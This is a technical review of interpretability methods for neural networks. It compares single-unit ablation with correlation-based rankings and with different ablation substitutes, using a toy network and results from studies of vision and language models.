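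If luck were behind the 10-point losses, there would also be many 10-point gains, because luck should produce gains about as often as losses. Zhou and colleagues plotted the largest gain for each unit in three layers of the Places network, and they describe these gains as slight. The classifier's success is also evidence against luck, because a worst-hit class picked by luck would be very hard to predict in networks the classifier had never been fitted to. I therefore think most of the large drops on Places are real, with some inflation. The inflation matters little for "waterfall", where 50 points is about 100 photographs, but it matters most for units near the 10-point line, so "more than half" may be an overcount.

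Zhou and colleagues used a random rotation of the layer as a control. The rotation mixes the 256 units into 256 new directions, each a weighted combination of all the units. The researchers set one of the new coordinates to zero and then reversed the rotation, which would otherwise restore the original activations. Removing a single unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, both in conv5 of AlexNet and in the last group of layers in ResNet18. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

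The rotation control partly addresses the concern about luck. Both tests search the same classes and images for the worst result, so luck alone would produce similar curves if removing a random direction changed as many answers as removing a unit. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether it does. A rotation preserves the layer's total squared activation, so the two procedures remove the same amount on average. But removing one of a few units with very large activations could still change more answers than removing any random direction, which would increase the effect of luck. The control is good evidence that class-specific damage is more concentrated in units than in arbitrary mixtures of them, but it can't be used to calculate how many points to subtract from a particular unit's score.

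It also doesn't cover the sequential removals. Choosing the most damaging of 256 units at every step again selects for an extreme result, whereas removing units in random order doesn't. The 28-point and 40-point figures are therefore probably somewhat too high if the same validation images were used for both choosing and measuring, and Zhou and colleagues mention no second set. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking and testing units on separate images, and still found severe damage.

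### Tests that avoid the search for the worst class

Researchers can avoid the search by fixing the class in advance. Kanda and colleagues took 597 AlexNet units that were more selective than the median and whose removal improved overall loss. For each unit, they looked at the category that activated it most. Removing the unit typically worsened the loss on that category and improved it on the others. Their selection of units almost guarantees the improvement, since the other 999 categories dominate the overall loss, but it doesn't guarantee the harm to the unit's own category, which supports Zhou and colleagues. However, the changes were tiny and came from five images per category, which they had chosen because the networks recognised them well.

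Two newer studies applied the same idea to groups of units. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing a model's face-selective units harmed face identification, while suppressing its body-, scene- or object-selective units barely affected it. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, found less consistent results in an audio model. Switching off 22 neurons that respond to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions, while switching off random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. But when they switched off 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz, the reported effect was an improvement on country and pop. The class a group responds to most strongly is therefore not always the one affected by removing the group.

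Another option is to keep the search and run it on a comparison group too. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided networks into groups of closely connected or correlated units. When they removed a group, they measured the gap in damage between the most and least affected classes, and compared it with the gap for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Luck widens the gap for random groups too, so it largely cancels out. Their groups were important to overall accuracy unusually often, but were almost never unusually class-specific. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the gap was roughly 20% to 35% smaller than for random groups. This is another case where overall importance and importance to particular classes differ. It is compatible with the results for single units, since a group can combine units that serve different classes.

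In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to account for random variation between training runs. They then tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average. Removing half of the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but 170 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Their threshold would flag about 50 classes by chance, so a count of 170 is clear evidence of a real effect, while the 68 classes flagged at 30% pruning are not much above the number expected by chance. This method doesn't carry over directly to single units, because a unit in one trained network has no exact counterpart in another.

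### Training can spread a class over more units

The size of the maximum class drop also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the maximum class drops became smaller. They also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Applying it to half of the conv5 units at a time greatly reduced both the maximum drops in that layer and the number of units that matched a concept. It also lowered overall accuracy by 2%. In conv4, the layer before, the maximum drops became larger.

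So a layer with a low maximum drop can still matter for recognising the class, because the information may be spread over many units. This spreading may also explain part of the contrast between the two 2018 papers, since Morcos and colleagues generally used batch normalization in their convolutional networks and the standard AlexNet in Zhou and colleagues' study did not have it.

### Whether networks need selective units at all

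Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that was present throughout its training. It can't show whether the network could have learned to do just as well without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos took up that question in *Selectivity considered harmful* by changing the training itself. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

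A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The network is still trained on the classification loss, so it must learn to classify the images with less selective units when α is negative and more selective units when α is positive.

In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered mean selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a similar network on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 while accuracy fell by only 2%. Rewarding selectivity on Tiny ImageNet reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and a high setting reduced it to about 25%.

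The penalty might move selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of removing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. They found that the penalty had lowered this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Class information may have to be easy to read out that close to the output.

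These experiments show that networks can reach good overall accuracy with less selectivity than they normally learn. Zhou and colleagues asked a different question. The experiments don't show that a normally trained network can do without its selective units, and because they measure only overall accuracy, they don't show whether accuracy on particular classes rose or fell.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selectivity in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then soon fell in all but the last of the network's four modules. A very strong penalty on selectivity in the first three modules harmed final accuracy if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first epoch. A mild penalty made little difference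 either way. Selective units in the earlier modules may therefore be mostly left over from a brief period when they were useful.

Ranadive and colleagues also ablated units throughout training. In the earlier modules, removing the most selective units always did less damage to overall accuracy than removing random ones, as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted, but in the last module it did more. Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues also found their strongest class effects in late layers, so results from those layers may not hold for the rest of a network.

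## How correlation-based rankings work and where they part from ablation

Correlational rankings show which units carry information about a class, and most need far less computation than ablation. They are a poor guide to which single unit the network needs, partly because the information a unit carries can be redundant or unused, and because a network may depend on units that carry no information about the class. The two approaches agree more often when researchers remove groups of top-ranked units.

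### Scores that compare activations with a class

For unit i and class k, Zhou and colleagues write class selectivity as:

selectivity(i, k) = (mean on class k − mean on other classes) / (mean on class k + mean on other classes)

The calculation needs recorded activations and class labels. Because ReLU removes negative activations, the result lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the unit is active on class k and inactive on all other classes.

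Leaving out the division gives the difference of means:

difference(i, k) = mean on class k − mean on other classes

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) introduced this ranking for language models in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They called it Probeless because it doesn't need a trained classifier, or probe. Their classes are grammatical properties, such as past and present tense. Their version sums the absolute difference over every pair of labels, whereas Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, keep the sign. A neuron that is less active on past-tense verbs could therefore rank near the top for tense in the original version and near the bottom for "past tense" in the later one.

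The division in the selectivity formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose a faint unit averages 0.02 on ski resorts and 0 elsewhere, while a strong unit averages 5 on ski resorts and 3 elsewhere. The faint unit has a selectivity of 1 and the strong unit only 0.25. But the difference of means is 0.02 for the faint unit and 2 for the strong one.

Class correlation uses the network's own answers instead of labels. With x for the unit's activation and p for the predicted probability of class k, the formula is:

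correlation(i, k) = mean of [(x − mean x) × (p − mean p)] / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of p)

For units that respond to several classes, this score is much lower than selectivity. Consider a unit that outputs 1 on every image of ten snowy scene classes and 0 on every image of the other 355 classes. Its selectivity for each snowy class is 0.95, because the nine other snowy classes barely raise its average over the remaining 364. If the network is always right and fully confident, the unit's correlation with each snowy class is only 0.31.

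Information gain measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about a label. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* sorts each neuron's activations into eight equally filled bins and calculates:

gain(i) = H(Y) − Σ P(bin b) × H(Y within bin b), summed over the bins

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y. It equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs with the label. The information gain ranges from 0 to H(Y), which is 1 bit if half the inputs have the label. The gain doesn't show the direction of the association, so a unit that is silent on the class and active on everything else can score as high as a unit that does the reverse.

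### Scores that depend on other units or other networks

All of these scores treat each unit on its own. A linear probe considers a whole layer together. It is a small classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the layer's recorded activations. Researchers train the probe and then rank units by the absolute size of their weights, written θ. Training minimises:

probe loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

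The last two terms penalize large weights. Fan and colleagues describe three versions. The L1 version, or lasso, sets λ₂ to zero and pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving only a few units selected. The L2 version, or ridge, sets λ₁ to zero. It shrinks weights without removing them and tends to spread weight across units that carry the same information. The mixed version, called the elastic net, uses both penalties.

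The choice of penalty can determine the ranking. Suppose three units are exact copies of one another and their probe weights must sum to 6. The L1 penalty is 6λ₁ for any split with no negative weights. The L2 penalty is 36λ₂ if one unit has all the weight, but only 12λ₂ if each has a weight of 2. So a ridge (L2) probe ranks the copies equally, while a lasso (L1) probe may rank one at the top and the other two at the bottom.

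Probe weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one unit's activations are a tenth as large as another's, it needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Researchers can therefore compare raw weights only after putting the activations on a common scale.

Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ranked neurons without any labels. Anthony Bau is a different researcher from David Bau, who led the work on VGG-16, although the 2019 conference listing for the translation paper names him as "David A Bau". The ranking rests on the idea that separately trained networks learn similar things, so a neuron with close counterparts in other networks is probably important. The researchers run all the networks on the same text and calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between neurons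 in different networks:

MaxCorr(i) = the largest |ρ| between neuron i and any neuron in any other network

MinCorr(i) = the smallest, over the other networks, of neuron i's best |ρ| in each network

If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.9 in one network and 0.3 in another, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.3. A third ranking orders neurons by the error in predicting each one from all the neurons of another network, so it can pick up information that is spread over many neurons in that network. A fourth, called SVCCA, ranks weighted combinations of neurons instead of single neurons.

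| Ranking | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Activations, labels | One score per unit and class, from −1 to 1 |
| Difference of means | Activations, labels | One score per unit and class, on the scale of the activations |
| Class correlation | Activations, predicted probabilities | One score per unit and class, from −1 to 1 |
| Information gain | Activations, labels | One score per unit and label, from 0 to H(Y) |
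| Probe weight | Activations, labels, a trained probe | One weight per unit and class, which depends on the other units |
| MaxCorr and MinCorr | Activations of several networks on the same inputs | One score per unit, from 0 to 1, not tied to a class |

### A toy network where selectivity and ablation disagree

Consider a network with four units that has to recognise one class, and suppose that half of the test images belong to that class. Units A, B and D output 1 on images of the class and 0 on other images. Unit C always outputs 1. The network calculates

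score = A + B − 0.5C + 0.25

and predicts the class when the score exceeds 0. Unit D has no outgoing weight, so it doesn't appear in the formula. The score is 1.75 on class images and −0.25 on the others, so the intact network makes no mistakes.

| Unit | Output on class images | Output on other images | Weight in the score | Class selectivity | Accuracy lost by zeroing the unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
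| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| C | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 50 points |
| D | 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 points |

The last two columns are perfectly negatively correlated. Other correlational scores do no better. The difference of means and the information gain in bits are both 1 for A, B and D and 0 for C. The class correlation is also 1 for A, B and D, but it is undefined for C because C's standard deviation is zero. A penalised probe with its own constant term would give C no weight.

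The disagreement over A and B comes from redundancy. Without A, class images still score 0.75, so the network recognises all of them. Without both A and B, they score −0.25, so the network misses every one and accuracy falls by 50 points. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model, where one unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Removing that unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of log-probability. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training spreads each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature's direction, the combination of activations that carries it, because ablating single units would systematically understate the feature's importance.

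Unit D contains information that the network doesn't use. No statistic on D's activations could reveal this, because they are identical to those of A and B. Researchers would have to look at the weights or intervene on the unit. Units in real networks are rarely cut off so completely, but their outgoing weights may be tiny, or later layers may cancel their effect. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) found that a unit's importance generally rose with its activation, but many highly active units still had low importance.

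Unit C has the opposite profile. Its activation is the same on every image, so it carries no information about the class, but it keeps the score on images outside the class below zero. Setting C to zero raises that score to 0.25, and the network then assigns every image to the class. Fixing C at its average of 1 would change nothing, so the damage depends on using zero as the replacement value. It's therefore debatable whether C is important or zero is just an unsuitable replacement.

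The toy network also shows that a selectivity ranking can fail for single units but still be useful for groups. Removing A, B or D alone doesn't lower performance, but removing all three lowers it by 50 points.

### Selective units matter most when they are also very active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation on groups of units in four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For each class, they placed the units of a layer on two axes, selectivity (defined as the plain difference of means) and magnitude (the unit's average activation over all images). They then divided the units into a 4 by 4 grid of 16 equally sized groups.

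For each group, they trained a linear probe to recognise the class from that group's activations. They also set those activations to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes by likelihood. They tested 50 classes on AlexNet and eight on each of the other networks.

Probe accuracy was high both for groups of units that were much more active on the class than on other images and for groups that were much less active on it. In AlexNet and VGG-16, by contrast, most of the damage from ablation came from removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active, and the damage fell sharply for neighbouring groups in the grid. In ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, removing the same group still did the most damage, but other groups mattered too. In MobileNetV2, highly active groups were consistently important, as one would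 expect if some of their units provided constant support as C does.

The size of the damage and the layer where it peaked also varied a lot by class. Zeroing the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. For "junco", a small bird, the damage never exceeded 60 places, and it peaked in the second-to-last layer.

These results suggest a weakness in the standard selectivity score. Its formula divides the difference of means by their sum, which removes most information about magnitude, so a weakly active unit and a strongly active one can both score 1. Hayne and colleagues suggest that averaging over strong and weak units could explain why earlier studies found only a weak relationship between selectivity and damage.

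Part of the magnitude effect may come from the ablation method. If two units have the same outgoing weights, zeroing an activation of 10 changes the next layer's input ten times as much as zeroing an activation of 1. Ablation therefore disturbed the most active groups the most. The damage is real, since the network uses those large activations, but an experiment that changed each group by the same amount might find a smaller difference in damage between groups.

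The test could also miss units that the network uses to rule a class out. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class in question. If a unit is nearly silent on photographs of juncos, setting it to zero there changes little. The network might still use that unit to avoid labelling other birds as juncos, but the mistakes caused by removing it would appear only on photographs of other birds. A probe's accuracy depends on both accepting juncos and rejecting everything else. So Hayne and colleagues have shown that the network doesn't need the quiet units to recognise a junco, but not that it ignores them.

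### Active channels can work against a class

A strongly active, well-connected unit may still lower the score for its class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues used gradients to estimate each channel's contribution, meaning how much the channel raised or lowered the network's top class score on a given image. At every ResNet-50 layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

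They then trained one set of sparse autoencoders on contributions and another on activations. These small networks describe each image's data as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or modes. For each class, they picked the mode that best tracked it, removed that mode's most prominent channels, and compared the loss of accuracy on that class with the loss on a different class. In ResNet-50, both kinds of mode could guide the removal, but with contribution modes, fewer channels had to be removed before the network could no longer recognise the class.

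The gap was more striking in a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and passes a long list of numbers for each patch through a series of blocks. Melander and colleagues treated each position in this list as a channel. Removing the activation modes' top channels didn't become more effective in later blocks, even though the modes tracked the classes more closely there, which would seem to make a correlational ranking more trustworthy. In the deeper half of the network, removing these channels hurt other classes more than the intended one. Melander and colleagues conclude that, with depth, the channels that cause the classification increasingly differ from the most active ones, and that the most active ones come to oppose the class. They compare the most active channels to inhibitory neurons in the eye, which carry information about a visual feature but suppress the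 response to it.

The transformer's MLP layers, which process each patch separately, more closely resemble unit D in the toy network. In the last MLP layer, the modes still tracked classes closely, but removing their channels affected the intended class only slightly more than other classes. However, there was little damage to detect, because removing an entire MLP layer lowered performance by only about 10%.

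These results are for groups of channels, not single ones, and the samples were small. Each of the six trials per layer used ten target classes with ten images each. The transformer's activations can be negative, but the autoencoder's default settings allow only non-negative patterns. If Melander and colleagues kept that setting, it may have made the activation modes worse. They note that summing over patches may not suit the way a transformer organises its computation. There is fairly good evidence that some active channels oppose a class, but it is less certain how common these channels are.

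*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a related distinction among the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Some features are more sensitive to the input, and others have more effect on the output. The paper argues that changing a model's behaviour requires selecting the second kind.

### The top neuron in five language models

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares information gain directly with ablation. Five language models had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. The study first found the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose removal made the answers worse. It then ranked the "neurons" in those heads, meaning the individual numbers in each head's output. The information-gain ranking scored each neuron by how well it separated these prompts from arithmetic questions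 that contained no record.

The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, their top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. The study suggests that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal.

A mismatch in first place is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. In two of the four models with a mismatch, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, the top ablation neuron separated retrieval prompts from the others almost perfectly by itself. Its AUC, the chance that a random retrieval prompt scores above a random other prompt, rounded to 1.000. Its information gain must therefore also be close to the maximum of 1 bit, so the neuron ranked first by information gain can't have scored much higher. Many neurons may be nearly tied at the top, so comparing the full rankings would be more informative.

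The difference is clearer in Qwen3-8B, where the neuron whose removal did the most harm had an AUC of only 0.665, about the same as randomly chosen neurons, even though the whole head reached 1.000. So the neuron that matters most to an answer isn't necessarily a good indicator of what is in the prompt. On network records from a different source, detectors built from the top ablation neurons scored below chance in three of the five models, while the whole-head detectors kept an AUC of at least 0.971.

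### What correlation does better

The most obvious advantage of correlation is that it takes less computation than ablation. Ablating all 4,224 convolutional units of VGG-16 one at a time would take about 154 million image evaluations. Measuring selectivity takes one run over the 36,500 validation images, and the activations recorded in that run give a score for every unit on all 365 classes. Probes take extra time to train, and MaxCorr requires several trained networks, but Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless ranking requires only averages and a sort.

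Correlational rankings also use only internal states that the network produces on real inputs, so they avoid the unfamiliar states that ablation can create. Antverg and Belinkov encountered this problem with M-BERT, a multilingual language model that represents each word with 768 neurons per layer. Zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the error rate. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. Neither result helps identify the neurons that encode a particular attribute, such as gender.

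Antverg and Belinkov got much more informative results by shifting neurons towards their average values for a different label. In one test on Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons caused errors in 49% of the model's predictions, and 37% of predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. When the same neurons were zeroed, these figures were 1% and 0%. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that the model hardly used these neurons. But the shifted states weren't natural either, since the top-ranked neuron was moved by eight times the difference between the two labels' averages.

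The same experiments show that a ranking that is good at finding information is not always good at finding what the model uses. When Antverg and Belinkov trained probes on each ranking's top neurons, Probeless usually did worse than rankings based on a linear probe or a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve. When they shifted the neurons instead, Probeless usually did best. For English tense in layer 2, shifting the top 30 neurons in the Probeless ranking made the model predict the right word in a different tense 38% of the time. The Gaussian ranking needed 150 neurons to reach 26%.

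That comparison somewhat favours Probeless. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the label averages, and Probeless selects the neurons for which this difference is largest, so it tends to produce the largest total shift for a given number of neurons. Its advantage may be partly due to this larger shift rather than a better choice of neurons.

For some purposes, whether the model uses the information doesn't matter. Someone who wants to build a snow detector from a network's activations needs units that respond reliably to snow. Unit D in the toy network would do this job perfectly, even though removing it has no effect.

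### When the two kinds of ranking agree

Correlation-based rankings agree best with ablation when researchers remove enough top-ranked units to overcome redundancy and measure the damage on the class used for the ranking. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did both with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, the study took 100 images that the network classified correctly and zeroed eight filters chosen mainly for their selectivity for that class. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%, compared with 3.6 points for random filters. The exception was "deer", where the selected filters did only 4.7 points more damage than random ones. Zhou and colleagues also found a strong relationship between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class, which is unusual because they removed units one at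 a time.

Agreement is also more likely when the task requires the information that the probe is trained to predict. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) examined networks that estimate the effect of a treatment. To estimate this accurately, a network has to account for confounders, which are variables that influence both who gets the treatment and their outcomes. The study trained linear probes to predict an important confounder, ranked neurons by the size of their probe weights, and removed them in bands. Removing the bands with the largest weights changed the estimated treatment effect the most.

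Rankings by correlation across networks have also done well when tested by ablating groups of neurons. Anthony Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only reproduced the English input. In an English–Spanish model, they zeroed the top 50 of 500 neurons according to MaxCorr, MinCorr or the regression ranking. This lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. SVCCA was even more effective, as removing just five of its top directions lowered the score by 15 points.

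The ranking doesn't reveal what the important neurons do, so the researchers had to examine them separately. In the English–Spanish model, the two neurons with the highest MaxCorr mainly tracked position in the sentence, which explained 92% and 88% of their variance. The third tracked which word the model was reading. Neurons that detected parentheses also ranked highly in most models.

Later studies extended the approach to larger language models. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another copy exceeded a randomly rotated baseline by more than 0.5. About 5% of neurons qualified. Zeroing them changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing "all non-universal neurons" reportedly had minimal effect. Taken literally, this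 would mean the model barely needed the other 95%, which would be very surprising. Zeroing universal neurons in the first layer also did far more damage than zeroing those in later layers, so part of the effect could depend on where the neurons are.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They matched two neurons from different models only if each was the other's closest match by Pearson correlation. In the language model Pythia-160M, 2,672 of 36,864 neurons had such a partner in GPT-2. Zeroing them made the model much worse at predicting text than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons with the same distribution over layers, so neither the number of neurons nor their layers can explain the difference. Dravid and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random samples.

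These tests compare large sets of neurons, such as the top and bottom 10% of a ranking. They support using cross-network correlation to find a group of neurons that matters to the network as a whole, but they don't establish that the neuron ranked 10th matters more than the one ranked 40th. MaxCorr also gives each neuron a single score, so it can't show which neurons matter to a particular class.

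## How the way a channel is removed changes its score

Every ablation replaces the output it removes with something else, and the choice of substitute can decide which units look important. Researchers mostly use zero, the unit's mean, its value on another image, or the constant that hurts performance least. In the toy network, zero and the mean produce opposite rankings. Ablating units one at a time has a separate weakness, which is that a unit gets a low score when other units can compensate for its loss. Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many combined removals, partly correct for this but still depend on the substitute.

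### Four substitutes for a unit's output

Setting a unit to zero, as Bau and colleagues did, shows what the network would output if the unit did not activate. In a network with ReLU, zero is often a normal value, because a unit outputs zero wherever its pattern is missing. Later layers therefore normally receive zero from a snow unit when a photograph has no snow. Zeroing that unit on a photograph of a ski resort removes true evidence of snow and also adds false evidence that there is none.

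Fixing a unit at its mean keeps its average level and removes everything that varies between images. This works well for a unit with a steady output, but less well for one that is usually inactive and occasionally very active, because its mean is a weak activation that it may rarely produce. The mean also depends on which images are averaged. A unit that responds to snow has a high mean over ski resort images alone, so fixing it at that mean might not harm the network's performance on that class.

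Resampling replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen image. The new value is one the unit actually produces, but it carries information about the wrong image. The damage also varies from draw to draw, so researchers have to average over many of them.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the newest option, optimal ablation, which replaces the unit's output with the constant that harms the network's performance least. It measures how well the network could do without any information from the unit if nothing else changed.

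In the toy network from the previous section, A, B and D signal the class, C is always on, and the score is A + B − 0.5C + 0.25. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points, under each substitute.

| Removed | Zero | Mean | Value from another image | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

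When a single unit is replaced, setting it to zero harms the network only if the unit is C, and setting it to its mean does so only if the unit is A or B. Setting A to its mean of 0.5 raises the score on images outside the class from −0.25 to 0.25, so the network assigns every image to the class. This may partly explain why Morcos and colleagues found the mean more damaging than zero. If most units in their networks were inactive on most images, as A is on half the images in this example, the mean would add false evidence to many images.

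### Activations the network never met in training

The value that replaces a channel's output can also put the network into a state that no real image produces. Training has not adjusted the later layers for such states, so the damage may come from their abnormal output rather than from the loss of the channel.

Resampling has this problem too, even though each value it uses comes from a real image. In the toy network, A and B are always equal on real images. Copying A's value from an image in the class to one outside it gives A = 1 and B = 0, and the network misclassifies the second image.

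Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping unit values between images almost unavoidably produces combinations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One image gives the values (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first unit's value from the first image with the second unit's value from the second image gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Enough swaps will also produce values outside any other shape except a box aligned with the axes, where every combination of values is natural.

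An unfamiliar state isn't necessarily misleading. If C changed from 1 to 0.9, the toy network would enter a new state but still classify every image correctly. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless when later layers produce the same output with or without it. They call a divergence pernicious when it activates pathways the network doesn't normally use, or changes the network's behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. An intervention that causes a pernicious divergence can even produce the result the researcher predicted, but through the wrong mechanism.

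*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes a dispute over how common dormant pathways are in practice. It builds test cases by taking real models and adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The researchers then know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of wrong information inserted by the substitute value, which can make the network treat the input as a different input or as something unlike any training example. They argue that unfamiliar combinations of activations are the wrong concern, because the value of almost any neuron can be worked out from the others in its layer, so nearly every ablation creates a combination the network has not seen.

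They illustrate the difference with a network that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the network should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. Replacing the component's value with its value from the other input makes the network give the wrong label a probability of 100%, so the loss is infinite. Only the loss of 0.69 reflects what the component contributed.

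### The constant that does the least damage

Optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. For unit u, Li and Janson define the best constant a* as the value of a that minimises

average over inputs of loss(network with u fixed at a, intact network)

The loss compares the altered network's predictions with those of the intact network, not with the labels. The unit's importance is the loss at a*. Because a* has no general formula, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. For a channel, a* could be one number for the whole map or a separate number for each position.

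No substitute that ignores the input can do better than a* on the inputs and loss in question. Any such random substitute is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member. In the toy network, resampling fixes unit A at 0 half the time, which leaves the loss unchanged, and at 1 half the time, which raises the loss by 50 points. The average increase is 25 points, compared with 0 for the best constant.

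If the rest of the network responds linearly to the unit and the loss is squared error, the mean is the best constant to replace it with. Most networks are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They removed each of 156 attention heads and MLP blocks. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By their definitions, most of the damage measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

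Optimal ablation is guaranteed to give the lowest loss, so only the size of the gap is informative. A better test uses circuits, which are small sets of connections that are supposed to be enough for a task. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for two tasks. With older kinds of ablation, an automatic search found circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss than the handmade ones on one task and 70% to 84% lower on the other, which made the handmade circuits look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had only 29% and 42% lower loss. If the handmade circuits contain the parts that matter, this favours optimal ablation.

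Li and Janson acknowledge that the method has limits. If a unit always carries strong, exact information, there may be no neutral constant, and some spoofing remains. Fitting the constants could also activate a mechanism that the network didn't previously use for the task. The method takes more computation too. Fitting a separate constant for every unit-class pair in the 2020 study would require 186,880 searches.

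### Backups and compensation

No substitute solves the problem caused by A and B being redundant in the toy network. Even the best constant gives each of them a score of 0, although removing both lowers performance by 50 points whatever the substitute.

Training with dropout can encourage this kind of redundancy, because a network benefits from keeping copies of useful information. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network would make only as many copies as it needed to withstand the dropout rate. They trained small digit-recognition networks with 10% to 30% dropout and then removed units at random. Training accuracy barely fell until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, it fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks trained on real ones, a difference that removing only single units would not have shown.

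Dropout therefore both helps and hinders an ablation study. Li and Janson point out that it makes zero a signal for "no information" that the network sees in training, so zero ablation measures deletion more accurately. But dropout also spreads computation over more units, which makes the scores less useful for locating it.

Compensation differs from redundancy in that later parts of the network change their output after the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, where ablating one attention layer caused another layer to make up for some of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it isn't just a result of training with parts of the network missing.

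Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single attention heads. They first calculated a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next word without passing through other components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the score actually changed:

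self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, and the score falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so ablation alone would show less than half of the head's direct contribution.

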